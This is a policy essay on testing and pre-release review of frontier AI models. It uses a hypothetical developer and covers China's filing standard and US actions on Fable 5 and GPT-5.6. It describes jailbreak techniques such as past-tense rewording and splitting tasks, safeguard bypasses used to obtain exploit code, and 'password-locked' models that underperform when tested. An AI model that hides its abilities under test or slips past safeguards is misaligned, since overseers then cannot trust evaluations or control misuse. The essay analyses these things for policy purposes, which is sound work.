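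Haste needs a different remedy. Larkfield may have planned four weeks of attacks on the filters and stopped after one because a rival was about to launch. Its staff would already know that the testing was incomplete, and an auditor could only confirm it. They would need more time, which a rule could give them by making both companies wait, such as a minimum testing period or a required approval.

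Developers themselves describe the problem as one of competition, and some of their weakened pledges depend on what competitors do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each offer would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Late safety reports also look more like the result of haste than deceit, since the companies could have avoided them by delaying release for a few weeks.

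Someone outside the company needs to check for honest errors. Larkfield's testers may have used weak attacks or measured the wrong version of the filters. Suppose they miss a serious flaw one time in five, and an outside team does too. If the two teams work independently and use different methods, both will miss it only one time in 25. If the outside team simply repeats Larkfield's tests, the chance stays close to one in five. An auditor who only checks whether Larkfield followed its own framework would add very little here. An outside reader can catch an error like the miscounted survey answer from the underlying data. The classifier gap called for monitoring after release, because a filter can stop working long after it has passed its tests.

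Remedies for one kind of failure can make another worse. A heavy fine for every wrong figure might deter companies from lying, but it would also lead honest companies to test less and write vaguely. Strict publication deadlines have a similar drawback. If Larkfield must publish its report on the day it releases Heron, it can comply by postponing the release or by rushing the report, and it will be tempted to rush if a rival is close behind.

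## What tests before release can and cannot show

Larkfield's report on Heron can be no better than the tests behind it, and the same is true of an auditor's opinion or a regulator's permit. Free release is the only arrangement that could work without tests, so doubts about testing count against all the others. They count most against a permit, because a wrong result can then keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

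### Kinds of evaluation

An ability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. The easiest ability tests to run are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark. Evaluators also set practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. If the code breaks into the test computer, the model has that ability. Such direct tests are seldom possible in biology, because nobody can responsibly ask a model for help with a real weapon and then try out the answer. Evaluators instead use exam questions or harmless substitutes, and have to infer from the results whether the model could give dangerous help.

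The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research up to December 2025, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in use. A model can get a multiple-choice question right through a shortcut, without having the skill it is meant to test. Once most models score close to full marks, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Models with similar scores can also differ in important ways. In one study, researchers retrained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

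Safeguard tests measure how easily people can get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. In red-teaming, the most common method, a team attacks the model and adapts its approach as it learns. The result depends on who is in the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they get. That is one reason Larkfield's testers got past Heron's filters in 2 of 100 attempts and an auditor's testers in 6. A team that finds nothing may have lacked time or access. Researchers have got past some models' trained refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Another company reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 soon after its release.

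Neither kind of test shows whether a model makes a dangerous person more dangerous than textbooks and search engines already do. An uplift trial tests this by comparing a group of people given access to a model with a group that has only the ordinary tools.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mainly measured how much they could help, not how well their safeguards worked.

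For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the substitute. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The people who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

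Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean anything. But there were some signs that AI helped a little. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

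Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to make much more difference, predicting on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the figure would have been 73%. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

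The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, because participants worked mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because users are becoming more skilled and developers are building better tools around the models. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, which a more practised user might have done. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

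A trial like this is also too slow to decide most releases. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. If Larkfield had started the same trial on 1 March, when it finished training Heron, and taken as long to publish, the results would have come out in late October, nearly five months after the planned launch. Trials like this are probably more useful for checking whether quicker tests predict how much a model helps people in practice. In this case, the benchmarks seem to have overstated the help novices would get.

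### How the set-up changes the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one set-up and 70.3% in another, according to figures from the benchmark's makers that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on tests for dangerous abilities can vary in the same way, though ARC-AGI-3 is not such a test.

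The difference comes from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used to test an earlier version of the model. The standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

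| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the best run on the standard harness scored lower and cost about $26,000. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model.

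Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other to find out what a model can do with its developer's tools. The second score matters more for safety, because attackers will use the best tools they can get. Suppose a law restricted any model that scored above 80% on a test of a dangerous ability. With a gap like GPT-6.2 Astra's, the choice of harness would decide whether the law applied, and a developer free to choose would have good reason to pick the weaker one. The law would need to specify the harness or require the strongest one available, though somebody might still build a better one after the release.

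Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and a dishonest developer could arrange this. *Certified Safe* mentions experiments in which researchers "password-locked" a model, so that it performed like a weaker one until someone entered the password. A regulator therefore has to make sure it is testing the same model customers will use, with all its abilities available.

### How many decisions would be wrong

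Even a fairly accurate test can lead a regulator to block many safe models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose the regulator reviews 1,000 models, far more than it would really see, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its test misses 10% of the dangerous models and fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator then blocks 90 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so half of the blocked models are safe. It clears 810 safe models and 10 dangerous ones, so about 1.2% of the cleared models are dangerous.

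More generally, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. Then

share of blocked models that were safe = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]

share of cleared models that are dangerous = *mp* / [*mp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)].

| Per 1,000 models | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Share of blocked models that were safe | Dangerous models cleared | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
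|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous; test misses 10%, wrongly fails 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 10 dangerous; same test | 9 | 99 | 92% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 dangerous; test misses 64%, wrongly fails 5% | 36 | 45 | 56% | 64 | 7.0% |

The last row roughly matches the novice trial, if a dangerous model is defined as one that doubles a novice's odds of success. The trial would miss 64% of such models, and the usual statistical standard allows it to wrongly fail up to 5% of harmless ones. A model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the trial would still have a 7% chance after passing, so a pass would be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

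Whether a failed test justifies a refusal depends on how much would be lost by refusing a safe model and by releasing a dangerous one. In the earlier economic example, Heron was worth $18 billion after a two-month review if it was safe, and would do $100 billion of harm if it was dangerous. Refusing it is therefore better if the chance of danger exceeds 18 / (18 + 100), or about 15%. In the first row of the table, a model that fails has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should refuse it even though half of its refusals will be mistakes. In the second row, the chance is only 8%, so refusing a model because of this one test would do more harm than good. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, an 8% chance would be far more than enough to justify refusal.

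A second test can help in the uncertain cases. If the regulator gives the 108 models that failed in the second row another test, with the same error rates but a different method, about 8 dangerous models and 10 safe ones will fail again. The chance that a failed model is dangerous rises from 8% after one test to about 45% after two. However, the regulator also clears about one more dangerous model and spends more time on the review.

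Nobody, including regulators, knows how often tests of frontier AI models give the wrong result. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, evaluators need models already known to be dangerous. Drug regulators have an easier job because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, they mostly know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage. AI evaluators could make some progress by training a model to show an ability only when given a password, then counting how often testers find that ability. But this would measure only how well testers find dangers that evaluators have already thought of.

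### Relying on more than a score

Defenders of review reply that a regulator can base its decision on more than a single score. *Certified Safe* points out that American rules for space launches limit the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001, but accepts that nobody could calculate such a figure for a frontier model. As an alternative, it describes requiring developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that the remaining risk isn't clearly unacceptable. The regulator would then judge the developer's precautions as well as the test results.

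In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Developers can also allow for uncertainty by adding a safety margin to a limit. If outside testers usually get past Larkfield's filters three times as often as its own staff do, and the limit is 3 in 100 attempts, Larkfield can set a limit of 1 in 100 for tests by its own staff.

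Several safeguards together can also be much stronger than any one of them. Suppose Heron's trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, its filters stop 90%, and account checks keep out 80% of the people who would make them. If the three fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of attempts succeed. But a person who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps may get past both the refusals and the filters. If every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the filters, 2% of attempts succeed. Safeguards outside the model, such as controls on laboratory materials, are less likely to fail for the same reason as the refusals and filters.

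Staged release lets a developer find faults while few people are using the model. If Heron's preview produces no failures in 3,000 typical uses, Larkfield can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in that kind of use is below 1 in 1,000. A preview is therefore good for finding common faults, such as a filter that stops working on long documents. It would reveal little about rare misuse, and attacks by paid experts remain a better test for that. Larkfield should decide before the preview which findings would postpone the public launch, or it may be tempted to go ahead on 1 June whatever it learns.

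After launch, the developer can monitor how people use the model and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Rare events cause the same problem here as before release. Suppose Heron gets 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are seriously malicious, and monitoring catches 9 of them but also flags one innocent request in 1,000. It will flag about 10,000 innocent requests a day, more than 1,000 for every malicious one it catches. But each false alarm leads only to a further check or a refused answer, whereas wrongly blocking Heron would cost $18 billion. A system with too many false alarms to decide a release can therefore still help decide which requests to examine.

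This is a good reply for models that stay on the developer's computers, but it is much weaker for open weights, which the developer can neither monitor nor recall. Even for a hosted model, monitoring can fail unnoticed, as it did for eleven months at Anthropic. Evidence of how well any of these precautions work in practice is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator that approved Heron because of its safeguards would still need tests of those safeguards.

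### A test good enough to support a refusal

Tests can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than they can prove that it is safe. If a model writes a working cyberattack, testers know that it can, but if it fails a hundred times, they may simply have used the wrong method. Tests may therefore be better grounds for refusing a release than for certifying a model as safe, as long as they measure the danger directly. A high score on a virology exam would be weak grounds for refusal, because a model can know the answers and still be of little help in a laboratory.

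The regulator should also base any refusal on a requirement it set before seeing the result, like those in the Certification Basis that *Certified Safe* proposes. Aviation rules set out such requirements in great detail. For example, the cabin crew must have an emergency way into the cockpit because the pilots might become incapacitated. Such requirements are harder to write for AI, partly because regulators may assume that future harms will resemble past ones. If regulators add a requirement late because of a newly discovered danger, they should give the developer a chance to respond.

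The regulator would need evidence that the step Heron helps with actually stops novices. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the people without AI grew cells, so help with that task would matter less than help with the tasks that almost everyone failed. The testers should use the version that Larkfield plans to release, with the tools an attacker could obtain, and a second team should be able to repeat the result. The testers should also run the same test on models already on sale. If those models give the same help as readily, blocking Heron's release would prevent little harm.

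Suppose the evidence meets these conditions and the limit for successful attacks is 1 in 100. Larkfield's own result of 2 in 100 doesn't show that Heron is over the limit, because a model exactly at the limit would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time. But suppose two outside teams each succeed 6 times in 100, for a total of 12 successes in 200 attempts. A model at the limit would average 2, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The regulator would then have good grounds to refuse the public launch until Larkfield repaired the filters and the teams tested them again. It would have much weaker grounds to refuse a preview for verified laboratories, which could be trusted with the same answers.

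## How China and the United States have cleared models

A regulator can refuse to approve Heron until Larkfield repairs its filters, but this works only if the regulator explains the problem, retests the repair promptly and holds Larkfield's rivals to the same limit. China and the United States have both made such decisions. Since 2023, China has required companies to file with the authorities before they open a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such rule, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two models offline and got OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

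### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. A draft from that April would have required an assessment for every generative service offered to the public. The final wording sounds narrower, but the CAC applies it to almost any chatbot open to the public.

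The CAC runs the filing of generative AI more like a permit. An older Chinese rule for recommendation algorithms mostly just requires a company to hand in documents within ten working days after its service starts. A provider of generative AI must first submit its assessment to the cyberspace office of its province, which examines the documents, tests the service and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. The provider can open the service to everyone only after this process. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but launched it publicly on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect.

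The Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said the process had taken months. The employee said the company failed the first time for reasons it didn't fully understand, asked other companies what to change, and passed on its second attempt.

The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024. Of these, 238 did so during that year, about 20 a month. The total passed 600 in late 2025. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office, so many small developers avoid the slower filing process.

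The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Larkfield could therefore let its own staff use Heron, or sell it only abroad, without filing. China's system controls what the Chinese public can use, so a company may train and privately use a much more dangerous model without asking the CAC.

### What the Chinese tests measure

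Since November 2025, providers have had a detailed national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, to help them prepare for the filing. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its official text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), states that it supports filing and registration. The standard lists 31 risks and sets minimum test sizes and minimum scores.

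| Test | Size of the question set | Minimum sample | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
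| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The provider writes the questions itself and must update them at least once a month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it must update every week. Before collecting training data from a source, it must check a sample and exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

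The test of excessive refusals prevents a provider from passing the other two tests by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions politics. The standard requires the chatbot to answer nearly all of a set of questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and an answer that "harms the national image" would count as a failure in the first test. The provider therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers.

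Most of the 31 risks concern content or ordinary legal wrongs. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are types of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy and answers that are badly wrong or useless. The list doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Help with a biological weapon could count as endangering someone's health or promoting terrorism, but providers don't have to test for it specifically.

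A model could pass with the weakness that Larkfield's biologists found. Suppose Larkfield writes 2,000 questions, including 20 requests for help with dangerous viruses. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these. If Heron gave dangerous help every time and answered everything else acceptably, it would score about 99%, well above the 90% it needs. A pass mark averaged over many risks suits a regulator who wants few offensive answers overall, but it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, because a single bad answer may be enough to cause one.

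China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, discusses dangers such as weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and not a condition of filing. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing does not cover. Until a law or standard does so, passing China's review is little evidence that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse.

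The standard's drafters included the companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Involving companies probably made the tests more practical, but it also let them influence the pass marks they would have to meet. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce its stricter parts when companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. After an important update, for instance, the standard calls only for the provider to repeat its own assessment.

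### Executive Order 14409

The American system for clearing models began with Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order disclaimed any intention of creating such a system. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how compulsory the testing should be. Under an unsigned draft, developers would have been asked to submit models 90 days before release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final order reduced this to a maximum of 30 days.

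The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure. A developer would first ask whether the National Security Agency (NSA) considered its model covered. If so, officials could examine the model during the 30 days. The government and the developer would also jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model early, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals got access to the model.

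This makes the review partly a head start for defenders, which is useful even if the government finds nothing wrong with the model. But the order doesn't specify what result would make a model unfit for release. The NSA's classified tests concern only cyberattacks, and Heron's known danger is biological, so the order might not cover Heron at all.

The order's denial that it requires licensing applies only to its section on frontier models. A later section preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so if officials kept Heron for 45 days, or told Larkfield to wait for their permission, Larkfield couldn't sue them for breaking the order.

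### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

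At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration code.

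If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this technique, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. But the government had published no evidence against that conclusion when it acted, and the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

Officials could still have had a good reason for a short halt. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure whether the Amazon report described one narrow gap or the first of many, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. That argument supports stopping the model for the days needed to repeat the experiment and compare other models. It weakens the longer the halt lasts, and Anthropic had already said publicly on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same.

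Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the government's own technical experts gave little support to the claim that the original safeguards were too weak for release.

The Commerce Department approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards but came back first, to a few known organisations, which are easier to trust than the whole public.

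The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the final step as the removal of a licence requirement in exchange for security commitments. This implies that Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense for those 18 days, but only to serve foreigners.

Neither of the government's explanations gives a standard another company could follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He also wrote to the company that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

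Beyond repairing one gap, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and an early look at its threat reports. It says some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier. Its customers got a more restricted model. The new classifier stopped harmless coding requests more often and sent them to the older Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable now refused basic questions about biology.

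### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to begin its upcoming release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability, not a general move towards stricter control.

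OpenAI complied on 26 June. It announced the preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it argued that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. Around 20 organisations had access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Accounts differ on who chose these organisations. OpenAI's public statement says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. A source cited by Tom's Hardware said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

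CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

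GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Because he didn't say what the changes were, other developers can't copy them, whether they made the model much safer or merely satisfied an official. Altman called government testing good as long as it is "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly.

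### The framework of August 2026

The order's 60 days ended at the beginning of August. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that researchers, allied governments and companies outside the meeting had to guess how the policy would work.

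Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing told her that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models together. They want to see each model as close to its final form as possible, whereas in July they might still have examined early versions.

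Asking for a finished model makes the test more informative, because developers often change safeguards shortly before launch. But it also delays the launch, because Larkfield has to finish Heron before the 30-day review starts and then spends most of that time waiting. If it could submit an unfinished version, it would keep improving the filters during the review.

Another reported rule would keep submitted models in high-security environments, where "employees would be limited from accessing" them. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using a model while the government examined it. That would be a rare limit on internal deployment. Without the rule's full text, the meaning is uncertain. The phrase may instead refer to government staff, since the June order required protection against insiders who might misuse or steal a model in the government's hands.

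Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, though Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. The exclusion could spare these companies a review, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government seems to have approved.

GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 have all come out since the summer. The order doesn't require the government or the developer to disclose whether a review took place, how long it lasted or what it found, so reviews could have taken place without being announced. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May for tests before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June, Anthropic promised early access, which would cover Fable 5.2 if it counted as a material advance in an area relevant to national security. These arrangements make some testing likely, but they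 don't show whether anybody used the full 30 days or asked for changes.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on the American left and right describe these events in almost the same words. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the President now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but mainly fears that nobody could detect an abuse. With a secret list of trusted partners, for example, the government could give a new model to one party's committee before an election and deny it to the other's.

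*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, by Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, suggests that the result may be worse than the "FDA for AI" that libertarians oppose. Londoño dislikes agency approval, but an agency set up by Congress must at least decide on technical grounds, give its reasons and let a company appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Thierer, who would let companies release models without permission, told Nolan that the administration's approach was likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's.

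Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for weeks before it launched Fable 5, and the directive came anyway. This suggests that passing a voluntary review would not protect Larkfield if another official saw a new report three days later.

In a letter to the administration on 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked nine questions, including which laws the administration relies on, how a company can present evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They wanted a public procedure set by statute. Adam Schiff, one of the five, introduced the MONITOR Act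 four months later.

The senators also argue that sudden withdrawals push customers towards Chinese models. They mention a Chinese AI laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. That is weak evidence, since many things move a share price and investors aren't the customers in question. The underlying argument is more convincing. A hospital that has built its software around Fable will want a second supplier after losing access without notice, and no government can switch off a model the hospital has downloaded.

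The administration says in its defence that its tests are voluntary and that the companies make the decisions. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. Only the tests and the threshold are classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that when an official was asked why the rest of the framework was also private, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

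The defence is legally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have launched in June without breaking any known order. But it describes the company's position less accurately, because Altman had just watched the government shut down his main rival's best models and, according to Axios' source, Lutnick had told him he wanted all the relevant parts of government to have "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. The defence fails for Fable 5, because a directive with legal force left Anthropic no choice, whether or not the directive was lawful.

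The results are a better defence of the administration's approach. It had no statute written for dealing with models that could find serious flaws in much of the world's software, but it got additional safeguards from both companies, and both models were on sale by 9 July. A formal agency might have needed longer to write its first rule. But this defence doesn't explain why the government couldn't publish its standard once it had one.

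### What CAISI can do

CAISI has done most of the technical work, although Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention it. The order assigns the design of the tests and the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The CAISI staff who examined GPT-5.6 therefore had no formal power over its release, but the senior officials who negotiated with OpenAI depended on what CAISI told them.

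HPCwire reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it began with its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. That pace would be enough if the largest American developers each released a few frontier models a year, but not if they submitted every significant update.

CAISI's annual budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million, is small for the job. If an experienced researcher costs $250,000 a year, including office and administration, the whole budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. If a third went on computing, the rest would pay for 40 people, who would have to cover cyberattacks, biology and safeguards for every developer. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50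 an hour, that one search cost over $1 million, or 7% of CAISI's annual budget.

CAISI gets around this by borrowing staff and computing power from the companies. OpenAI sent experts to Washington, and Anthropic has promised people and a significant amount of computing power. This is sensible in the short run because the developer's staff know how the model works, but it also lets a company speed up or slow down its own review. Larkfield's engineers could answer every question in an hour or take a week over the awkward ones. A small developer couldn't spare engineers for Washington and might wait longer for the same test.

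### Speed, consistency and independence

| | China's filing | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Interim Measures of 2023 | Export-control law | A request |
| Standard available in advance | Yes, in detail | No | No |
| Who decided | The CAC, after a provincial office | The Commerce Department | OpenAI in law, after talks with several departments |
| Delay | Often months | 19 days off the market | 13 days between preview and public launch |
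| What the public can see | A list of services that passed | The company's account and brief statements by Lutnick | The company's account and a denial that approval was necessary |

The American interventions were much faster than the two-month review in the earlier calculations for Heron. But cabinet members dealt with each of them personally, which they can't do for 20 models a year. They were also fast because officials negotiated over one suspected weakness instead of examining everything the model could do. China handles far more services, though each one waits longer. It can handle that many partly because many of its tests consist of marking answers to prepared questions.

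China's written standard gives it an advantage in consistency, because a provider knows that it needs 90%. The Hangzhou company's experience suggests that this isn't enough, since officials also judge answers whose acceptability depends on current politics. The American cases are harder to reconcile with each other. The government stopped Fable 5 over an ability that Anthropic also found in eight other models, including a Chinese one, but left those models on sale. It withdrew Fable without warning after launch, whereas OpenAI could discuss GPT-5.6 with it beforehand and keep 20 customers. Some of this difference may reflect learning from the Fable case, since OpenAI's came second, but outsiders can't tell how much without a published rule.

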